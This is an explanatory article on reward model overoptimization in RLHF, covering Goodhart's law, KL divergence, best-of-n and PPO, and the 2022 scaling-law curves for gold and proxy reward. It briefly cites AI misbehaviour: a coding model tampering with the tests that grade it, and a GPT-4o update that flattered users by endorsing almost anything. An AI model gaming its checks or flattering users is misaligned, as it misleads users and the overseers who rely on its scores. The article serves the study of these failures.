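# Reward model overoptimization: how Goodhart's law was measured, and what the curves are good for

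## What was Goodhart's law in AI before it was measured?

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model to give answers people like. People can't judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. At first the answers improve along with the score, but if training goes on long enough, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising.

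Commercial systems still run into this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that endorsed almost anything a user wrote. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. In the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert blames a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which outweighed the other rewards in training. The update had looked good on benchmarks and in user trials.

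The worry is much older than chatbots, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 1960 statement of it by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. That paper defines overoptimization as the range in which true reward falls as proxy reward (the score that training pushes up) rises, and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Reward hacking is a broader term for any high reward that a system gets in a way its designers did not want, such as when a coding model tampers with the tests that grade it. For decades the evidence for these problems consisted of anecdotes and a few rough plots, until Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted formulas to the rise and fall of true reward.

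### A footnote about money

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968. One of his first tasks was to find out whether the Bank could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, from their incomes and the level of interest rates. In 1970 he concluded that it could. The Bank used his result to argue for scrapping its direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone would apparently keep the quantity of money in check, and it announced the new regime in 1971.

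Lending and the broad measure of money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation predicted. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his equation broke down within a couple of years, and he thinks the reform itself was a large part of the reason. Newly free to compete, banks bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept working. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the equation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

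Charles Goodhart stated the law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The host, the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, as the first to mention Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

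The best-known version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about examination results that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, extends the point to the metrics that universities use to judge scientists. AI researchers usually quote Strathern, but Goodhart's version fits their problem better. He described a relationship that held in the data while nobody put pressure on it. A reward model relies on such a relationship, between features of an answer and people's approval, and training then puts heavy pressure on it.

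### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which do not all predict the same curve.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest proxy values also favors large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. The players would be better than a random draw, but worse than their heights suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, though it is fairly benign. In their simplest model, where the error follows a normal distribution, stricter selection on the proxy still raises the goal on average, but by less than it raises the proxy.

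In extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks the goal over the observed range, but selection moves outside that range, where the relationship fails. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly in ordinary weather but too low in a gale beyond its design limits, so a forecast based on its readings would underestimate the damage from such a gale. The relationship can fail because the world behaves differently outside the observed range, or because the fitted rule was too simple and left out terms that were too small to notice in ordinary cases.

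Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in a way that raises the measure without advancing the goal. Grades correlate with learning, for example, but a teacher who raises the grades in the register doesn't make students learn more.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party with its own aims responds to the measure. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and local people bred cobras to collect it. Goodhart's banks were perhaps more like the cobra breeders than like the basketball coach.

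The first two mechanisms seem the most likely to affect a reward model. The people who supply its training data disagree with one another, which adds noise to the data. They also judge answers from models that have not yet been strongly optimized, so strong optimization leads to answers unlike any they saw.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that developers have already trained on a large body of text and then, usually, on human-written examples of the task. Researchers call this model the initial policy or the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

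The next ingredient is comparisons, in which people read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 of these comparisons.

From the comparisons the developers train the reward model. It is typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, r, for each response. To connect numbers with choices they use a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

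P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses score the same, the predicted chance that the labeler chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the labelers' choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability. When the model gives A an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13 if the labeler chose A and 2.13 if the labeler chose B. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

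The remaining step is optimization, which is commonly done in one of two ways. The simpler one, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the initial policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the language model unchanged but requires generating n responses for each one used.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), called "proximal" because it restrains each update to keep the new policy close to a recent one. As Gao and colleagues point out, this restrains how fast the policy changes, and only indirectly how far it moves from the initial policy. Over many updates, the policy can still move far from where it started.

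### KL divergence, the unit of distance

Researchers measure how much a policy has changed from its initial version with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible response, they divide its probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial policy and take the natural logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each response by its probability under the optimized policy. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the optimized policy often writes things that the initial policy almost never wrote.

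Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy case that makes the arithmetic easy. A model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. Apply best-of-2 with a reward model that recognizes the good one. The bad answer now comes out only when both draws are bad, a quarter of the time, so the probabilities have gone from 50/50 to 75/25:

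KL = 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

A policy that always gave the good answer would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, from the starting policy, and more selection on this reward could not move it any further.

For best-of-n in general, researchers had long used a formula that requires no knowledge of the language model at all:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The leading term is ln n because the best of n draws is roughly a draw from the top 1/n of the distribution, and confining a policy to a set of responses with initial probability 1/n gives a KL divergence of exactly ln n nats. The correction arises because the best of n sometimes falls below the top 1/n. We can calculate it by ranking all responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is uniformly distributed on this scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. The KL divergence is the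 average logarithm of that density for the winning draw, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-64 sampling gives a KL divergence from the initial policy of about 3.2 nats, best-of-1,000 gives 5.9 and best-of-60,000 gives 10.0. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so best-of-n is poorly suited to reaching large divergences.

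The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that without this assumption, the formula gives only an upper bound. In the two-answer example, it gives 0.193 nats for n = 2, while the true value is 0.131. As n grows, the formula's value rises without limit, but the true value stays below 0.693. The error is small when every response is so improbable that the same one hardly ever appears twice among the n draws. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but one-word answers do not, so the formula's values should not be read as exact distances for them.

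Developers also commonly use KL divergence to restrain the policy during training. They subtract a penalty from its reward, equal to a coefficient times its KL divergence from the initial policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason amounts to a defence against extremal Goodhart, though they did not use the term.

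### What researchers had seen by the summer of 2022

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happened when the KL penalty was weak. They used PPO to train a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries people liked less.

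This happened even though the reward models were generally good at predicting labelers' preferences. On summaries of news articles, which it was not trained on, the team's largest main reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. That model was a later version than the one in the overoptimization test, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how a reward model will hold up once a policy is optimized to exploit its errors. One such error was a bias toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

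ROUGE, an older automatic measure of summary quality, counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference text. When the team used best-of-n sampling to optimize for ROUGE, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with the learned reward models. The learned models were therefore better proxies, but it was still unclear how far they could be optimized before quality fell.

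*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described overoptimization in a conversational assistant. Some of the team's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

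They knew that a rigorous test would mean saving copies of the policy at intervals during training and having people compare them. That was slow and expensive, so they mostly split their comparison data in half instead and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and used the other only to check the results. The two scores agreed early in training, but in one run they diverged after about 150,000 training samples, with the checking model giving the lower score. Across seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

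Splitting the data catches errors peculiar to one half, but not errors that both halves share. Both reward models were trained on the same kind of data, so a bias common to the labelers would appear in both, and they could agree in scoring a bad answer highly. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this and called the experiments inconclusive for that reason. Lambert draws a related distinction between overfitting and overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, which fresh data from the same source will reveal. An overoptimized policy does earn higher scores from the reward model, on new prompts as well as old, and the problem is what the reward model measures.

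In the same experiments, the reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence (written as d in later work) for much of training, so quadrupling the KL divergence roughly doubled the gain. Bai and colleagues offered an explanation. The initial policy has not been optimized for this reward, so it should not be at a maximum, and a small change to it moves the reward in direct proportion. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the initial policy, and near a minimum it grows with the square of the change.

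In the two-answer model, raising the probability of the good answer from 50% to 60% requires a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it from 50% to 70% requires 0.082. Doubling the gain requires about four times the KL divergence, so the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

Bai and colleagues found the linear relation striking and hoped it would make training more predictable. But it described reward model scores, which matter less for overoptimization than human judgments do. When crowdworkers compared policies from a later stage of the project, their ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

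The nearest thing to a measurement of the turning point was an April 2022 OpenAI post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao. Much of it explains how to estimate the true reward under best-of-n without wasting samples. The method starts with N answers that have both proxy and true scores. It takes every group of n answers, finds the one with the highest proxy score in each group, and averages the true scores of those winners. The same N answers can be reused for every n up to N. The post applied this method to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web to answer questions. Best-of-64 had outperformed reinforcement learning there, at a distance of only about 3.2 nats.

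The post reported that, under reinforcement learning, the true objective began to decrease at a KL divergence of around 10 nats in summarization and the other settings OpenAI had studied. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach that divergence. This was useful, but only as a rule of thumb, because the post didn't explain how the turning point shifts with the size of the reward model or the amount of data used to train it. Bai and colleagues, with different models and data, worked at distances of up to 100 nats. The post also warned that "not all nats are equal", since best-of-n gains more from a small KL divergence than reinforcement learning does.

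### Why nobody had fitted a curve

By the middle of 2022, researchers had seen the true reward rise and then fall, and they had a square-root law for the proxy and a rough location for the peak. They did not yet have a formula for the true reward, mostly because human labeling was expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time just to produce training data for one reward model.

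Measuring overoptimization with human labels takes many comparisons. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer a policy's answers to fixed reference answers, with a standard error of one percentage point. If preferences are split nearly evenly, that takes about 2,500 comparisons. A curve with ten points takes 25,000, and repeating it for eight sizes of reward model takes 200,000, about three times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in total. Even this may be too few, because neighbouring points near a peak can differ by only a percentage point or two. The researcher also can't reuse the labels much in reinforcement learning, because every new policy writes new answers.

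Gao and colleagues also noted that the effects are small, that each estimate needs many labels, and that fitting a formula needs many estimates. They therefore used a large reward model in place of the human labelers.

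## How was overoptimization measured in 2022, and what curves fit it?

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate its preferences, as ordinary reward models learn to imitate people's. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

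Scoring answers with the gold model takes only compute, so the researchers could measure true reward at as many points as they needed. Using a gold model also makes the results easier to interpret. When people dislike the answers of a heavily optimized policy, the reward model may be wrong, or the labelers who supplied its training data may have wanted something different from the people who judged the answers. In the synthetic experiment, the same gold model labels the training data and judges the answers, and it always gives the same answer the same score. If gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the proxy must have learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly.

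This method does not detect errors in the gold model itself. In the version of the paper published in 2023, Gao and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound on overoptimization.

### From comparisons to scores

The initial policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that the team had fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human-written demonstrations. The prompts were instructions for a wide range of tasks. To make training data, the team used the policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, then labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and held back 10% to test the proxies.

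These labels contain no noise. The better response always won, and a narrow win counted the same as a clear one. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results. Removing the noise can change many labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reran the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and labeled 300,000 comparisons in two ways. The better response always won in one set and won with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula in the other. The two sets disagreed on 33.6% of the comparisons.

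The proxy reward models in the 2022 experiment had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two smaller ones, but left them out because they did little better than chance and did not fit the trend. This seems defensible, although dropping points that are off the trend is usually a bad sign in curve fitting, because a reward model that can barely tell good answers from bad ones gives optimization almost no useful signal. But the curves therefore describe only reward models that do clearly better than chance.

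The team then optimized the policy with either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The PPO runs used no KL penalty, except for those that tested the penalty's effect. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly quadratically with the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly.

For best-of-n, they estimated the gold score at every n with the method from OpenAI's April 2022 post, which averages over all groups of n answers from one pool. The details come from an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021). Rank the N answers in the pool by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best). The answer at rank i wins a group whenever the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Out of all possible groups of n, the share that it wins is

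weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's gold score by its weight and adding up gives the estimate. With four answers and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs, and the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. When n is close to N, nearly all of the weight falls on a few top-ranked answers, and at n = N it all falls on one. The estimates for the largest n therefore depend on averaging over many prompts.

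Because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which makes every curve start from zero. They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the initial policy's average. (They later decided that the scaling was unnecessary, but kept it.)

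The noiseless labels created another distortion. Suppose answer A has a gold score 0.1 higher than answer B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a 52% preference for A, but the label records only that A won. A proxy trained on such labels becomes overconfident and puts its scores too far apart. After the experiments had finished, the team corrected this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen to bring the proxy's predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set. Rescaling cannot affect best-of-n, since the same answer still has the highest score when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. The team expected little effect on reinforcement learning either, because the algorithm that updated the policy's parameters is insensitive to the overall scale of the reward.

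### The two formulas

Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The shapes of the curves differed, and Gao and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each. R is the gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and alpha (α) and beta (β) are coefficients fitted to the data:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

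The best-of-n formula expands to αd − βd², an upside-down parabola. The gain, αd, grows in proportion to d, and the loss, βd², grows with its square. In the reinforcement-learning formula, the loss is βd ln d, which grows more slowly than d² at large distances, so the curve declines more gradually after its peak.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the curve's initial slope. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold reward at a KL divergence of exactly 1 nat, where the loss term is zero because ln 1 is zero. The coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. They changed smoothly with proxy size, which is why Gao and colleagues call the formulas scaling laws.

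Gao and colleagues used KL divergence for the horizontal axis. When a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that it is not a true distance, they replied that they had mostly followed earlier work and that their analysis does not require a true distance.

For best-of-n, the team calculated the KL divergence from n with the standard formula, which gives only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues guarantee that this bound is nearly exact if every response is rare enough, but the requirement gets stricter as n grows. At n = 60,000, every response would need a probability below one in several billion.

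The team calculated d from n, so the best-of-n formula in effect predicts gold reward from n. If the standard formula overstates the KL divergence, the claim about how far the policy has moved is wrong, but the prediction of gold reward is unaffected.

### Where the curves peak

Both formulas have a single peak, which we can find by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). Putting this value back into the formula gives the height:

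R = α × α/(2β) − β × α²/(4β²) = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). There the factor α − β ln d equals β, so the height of the peak is β times its distance.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
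| d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The last row shows where the bracket in each formula reaches zero, which means the policy is, on average, no better than when it started. For best-of-n, this happens at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it happens at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

The best-of-n gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score itself, which is correct only when α = 2. The 2023 version has the same caption.

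### A worked example

With made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 1/0.4 = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The peak's height is 1/0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations. The matching n satisfies ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25. For large n the fraction is almost 1, so ln n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
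| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten samples give almost three-quarters of the maximum gain. Going from 100 samples to 1,400 adds only 0.07 standard deviations, and increasing to 60,000 loses 0.09. The curve is very flat near its peak, which is why locating the peak would take so many human labels. The flatness also means that taking too many samples in best-of-n does fairly little harm in this example. A developer would lose the whole gain only at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion samples per answer.

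The same coefficients give absurd results in the reinforcement-learning formula. They would put the peak at about 3,000 nats, with a gold reward nearly 11 standard deviations above its starting value. An α or β fitted for one method therefore can't be used in the other's formula.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, again chosen only for illustration, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^1.5, or 4.48, which is about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 0.90. If a slightly better reward model lowered β by 10%, to 0.18, the peak would move from 20 nats to 35. In the best-of-n example, the same cut moves the peak only from 6.25 nats to 7.7. The ratio of the coefficients is in an exponent in the reinforcement-learning formula, so a small error in either one can put the predicted peak far from the true one.

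### The advance prediction

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and curves fitted only to the earlier data predicted the new results accurately. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit alone, because a formula with two adjustable coefficients will often fit data that rise and then fall.

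The extrapolation was shorter than the jump in n suggests, since d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, but the worked example suggests it was long enough to expose a wrong formula. Suppose a researcher fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, using the points at n = 10 and n = 1,000. The fitted formula would predict that gold reward keeps rising, from 1.25 at n = 1,000 to 1.34 at n = 60,000, while the correct best-of-n formula predicts a fall to 1.16. Any measurements precise enough to trace the curve should show which prediction is right.

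The reinforcement-learning formula has weaker support. The team fitted it to the early part of the runs and checked it against the later part, but they had chosen it over other formulas partly because it extrapolated better, so the check wasn't an independent test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides some outside support. It applied the formula to methods that train no separate reward model and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

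### Why a logarithm?

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out candidates on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known defect. Its slope, α − β − β ln d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so taken literally, the formula implies infinite improvement per unit of d at the very start of training.

They tried to avoid this. One candidate replaced ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the initial slope exactly α, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would have added a third coefficient. Another candidate was a power law:

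R = d(α − βd^γ)

This power law also has a finite initial slope, and it has a third coefficient, gamma (γ). The best fits had small values of γ, for which the power law is almost the same as the logarithmic formula because d^γ is close to 1 + γ ln d. With γ = 0.1 and d = 5, the two expressions are about 1.17 and 1.16. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the logarithmic formula, which has one fewer coefficient.

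Setting γ to 1 in the power law gives the best-of-n formula, and letting γ shrink toward zero, with the constants adjusted, gives the reinforcement-learning formula. The two methods differ in how quickly the loss grows with distance.

For a single training run, the infinite slope at d = 0 is mostly harmless because the slope grows so slowly as d approaches zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the slope is 0.3 at d = 1 and only 1.2 at d = 0.01, a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats. A theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* shows that if true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at distance d can gain more than √2 × d. With the coefficients above, the formula exceeds that limit only below about 0.0001 nats, where nobody would use it.

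It becomes a problem when someone applies the formula to many short stretches of training. Developers can collect fresh comparisons partway through, train a new reward model on them, and continue from the current policy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

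R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold reward. In the example with its peak at 20 nats, covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the gold reward from 0.90 to 2.14. Some benefit is plausible, since each round starts on the steep part of a new curve. But ln k has no upper limit, so the predicted gold reward grows without limit as k increases. If the initial slope were finite, the benefit would level off. Gao and colleagues recognized that the result could hold only up to some number of rounds, and left finding that number to later research.

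### What the formulas do not fit

The team had less success fitting the proxy reward, even though its curve looks simpler. The proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, as Bai and colleagues had found, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly because they curve slightly downward. The team also saw a bend at small distances and a few outliers among the smallest reward models and datasets. They also tried the gold formulas, which gave much smaller values of β, but the fitted curves fell below the actual proxy scores at larger distances.

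In ordinary training, a developer sees only the proxy reward. Without a reliable formula for it, the developer can't use the curves to predict how wide the gap between proxy and gold reward will become.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. All the published curves come from InstructGPT's prompts and GPT-3 models, and the team mostly used default PPO settings, cautioning that other settings might produce different trends. The 2026 rerun uses a looser version of their result, in which gold reward at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence and later declines. This version doesn't specify the exact shape of the decline, which the two formulas were meant to describe.

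The curves describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. Gao and colleagues published the best-of-n winners for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from an experiment with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
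| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, because each larger sample includes the smaller ones. The gold score rises, falls and rises again. A developer who stopped at n = 10 would have got the correct answer but would have got "tornado" at n = 100, even though the average curve may well be higher there. The gold model gives its highest score to the pothole, slightly above the sponge.

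## Why does true reward rise and then fall?

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error, so the formulas describe how gold reward rises and falls but don't explain why. The rise has a short mathematical explanation, but there are several competing explanations for the fall. Noise in the proxy is the most obvious one, and it doesn't explain the fall on its own.

### The square-root ceiling

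Suppose that rewards under the initial policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no policy at a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K) in average reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves this with an inequality that holds for any function f of a response:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + ln(average of e^f under the initial policy)

The proof compares a response's probability under the new policy, P, with its probability under the initial policy, Q. The initial policy's average of e^f is at least the new policy's average of e^f × Q/P. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of the initial policy's average of e^f is at least the new policy's average of f + ln(Q/P). The new policy's average of ln(Q/P) is −K, and rearranging gives the inequality.

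Now let f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward, μ is its average under the initial policy and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of e^f under the initial policy is e^(t²σ²/2). Substituting this and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). A policy that shifts the whole bell curve upward without changing its shape reaches this ceiling exactly. Best-of-n comes close to it when it selects on the reward itself, here with σ = 1:

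| n | KL divergence (nats) | Ceiling | Average best of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same ceiling for any reward whose tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's, and pointed out that a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Exceeding it requires fatter tails, and slightly fatter ones add a term proportional to K itself to the ceiling.

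The ceiling applies to any score, so it limits both proxy reward and gold reward. It is consistent with the square-root law that Bai and colleagues had found for the proxy, and with the diminishing returns early in the gold curve. But a policy that gets steadily worse also stays below the ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't explain why gold reward falls.

### Noise causes a shortfall, not a fall

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent random error Z. If both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold reward at a given proxy score is

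gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

with both gains measured from the initial averages. Selection on the proxy goes partly to quality and partly to luck, in proportion to their variances. With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, so a proxy gain of 3 means a gold gain of 2.

Together with the ceiling, this gives the shape the whole curve would have. The proxy's standard deviation is √1.5, so a proxy gain of 3 takes at least 3 nats. Optimizing the gold reward directly could have raised it by 2.45 over the same 3 nats. At 12 nats, the proxy gain is 6 and the gold gain is 4. Both scores are straight lines when plotted against d, and the gold line is less steep.

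The fraction stays positive however large the error variance is, so gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues derived nearly the same result for small, bounded errors of any shape. Their own gold scores did fall, so they concluded that either the noise breaks these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is occurring.

A developer could remove the shortfall in this model by multiplying every proxy gain by two-thirds. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a proxy with this kind of correction built in, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparison data. On average, a policy's proxy reward then equals its true reward, so raising one raises the other. The limited data also limits the gain, but true reward doesn't fall. Overoptimization therefore requires a proxy that is badly calibrated, not just uncertain, on the responses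 that optimization finds.

### What alpha and beta might mean

Gao and colleagues used the noise model to interpret their coefficients. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and the gold formulas start with the term αd. They attributed the difference between these two slopes to regressional Goodhart. They expected β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data.

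Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will then produce answers that are far too long. The team had seen policies do this in other experiments. On this interpretation, β falls smoothly with the size of the reward model because larger models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. It also implies that retraining the reward model partway through, which adds only a term containing β, does not reduce the regressional part.

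This is plausible, but the team didn't test it. They never varied noise and unfamiliarity separately to see which coefficient moved. The labels contained no noise, so any "noise" must come from the proxy's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues also thought that causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional kind in their data. For example, long answers might be better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding would raise the proxy score without raising quality.

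Another problem with the reinforcement-learning formula is that its split between α and β depends on the unit of distance. The earlier example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 4.48. If we measure distance in units of 4.48 instead, the same curve has α = 0.9 and β = 0.9. The ratio of the supposedly regressional coefficient to the supposedly extremal one drops from 2.5 to 1, though the policy and the reward model haven't changed. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, since its α is the slope at the start of the curve.

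### Features the proxy leaves out

Gao and colleagues compared extremal Goodhart to a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), whose toy examples produce very similar curves. In this model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

One of the examples is a system that recommends content. People care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system gives up diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, utility rises until all four equal 5, where it is 20,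 and then falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, the proxy is at its maximum of 14.1 and utility is also 14.1, lower than at the start.

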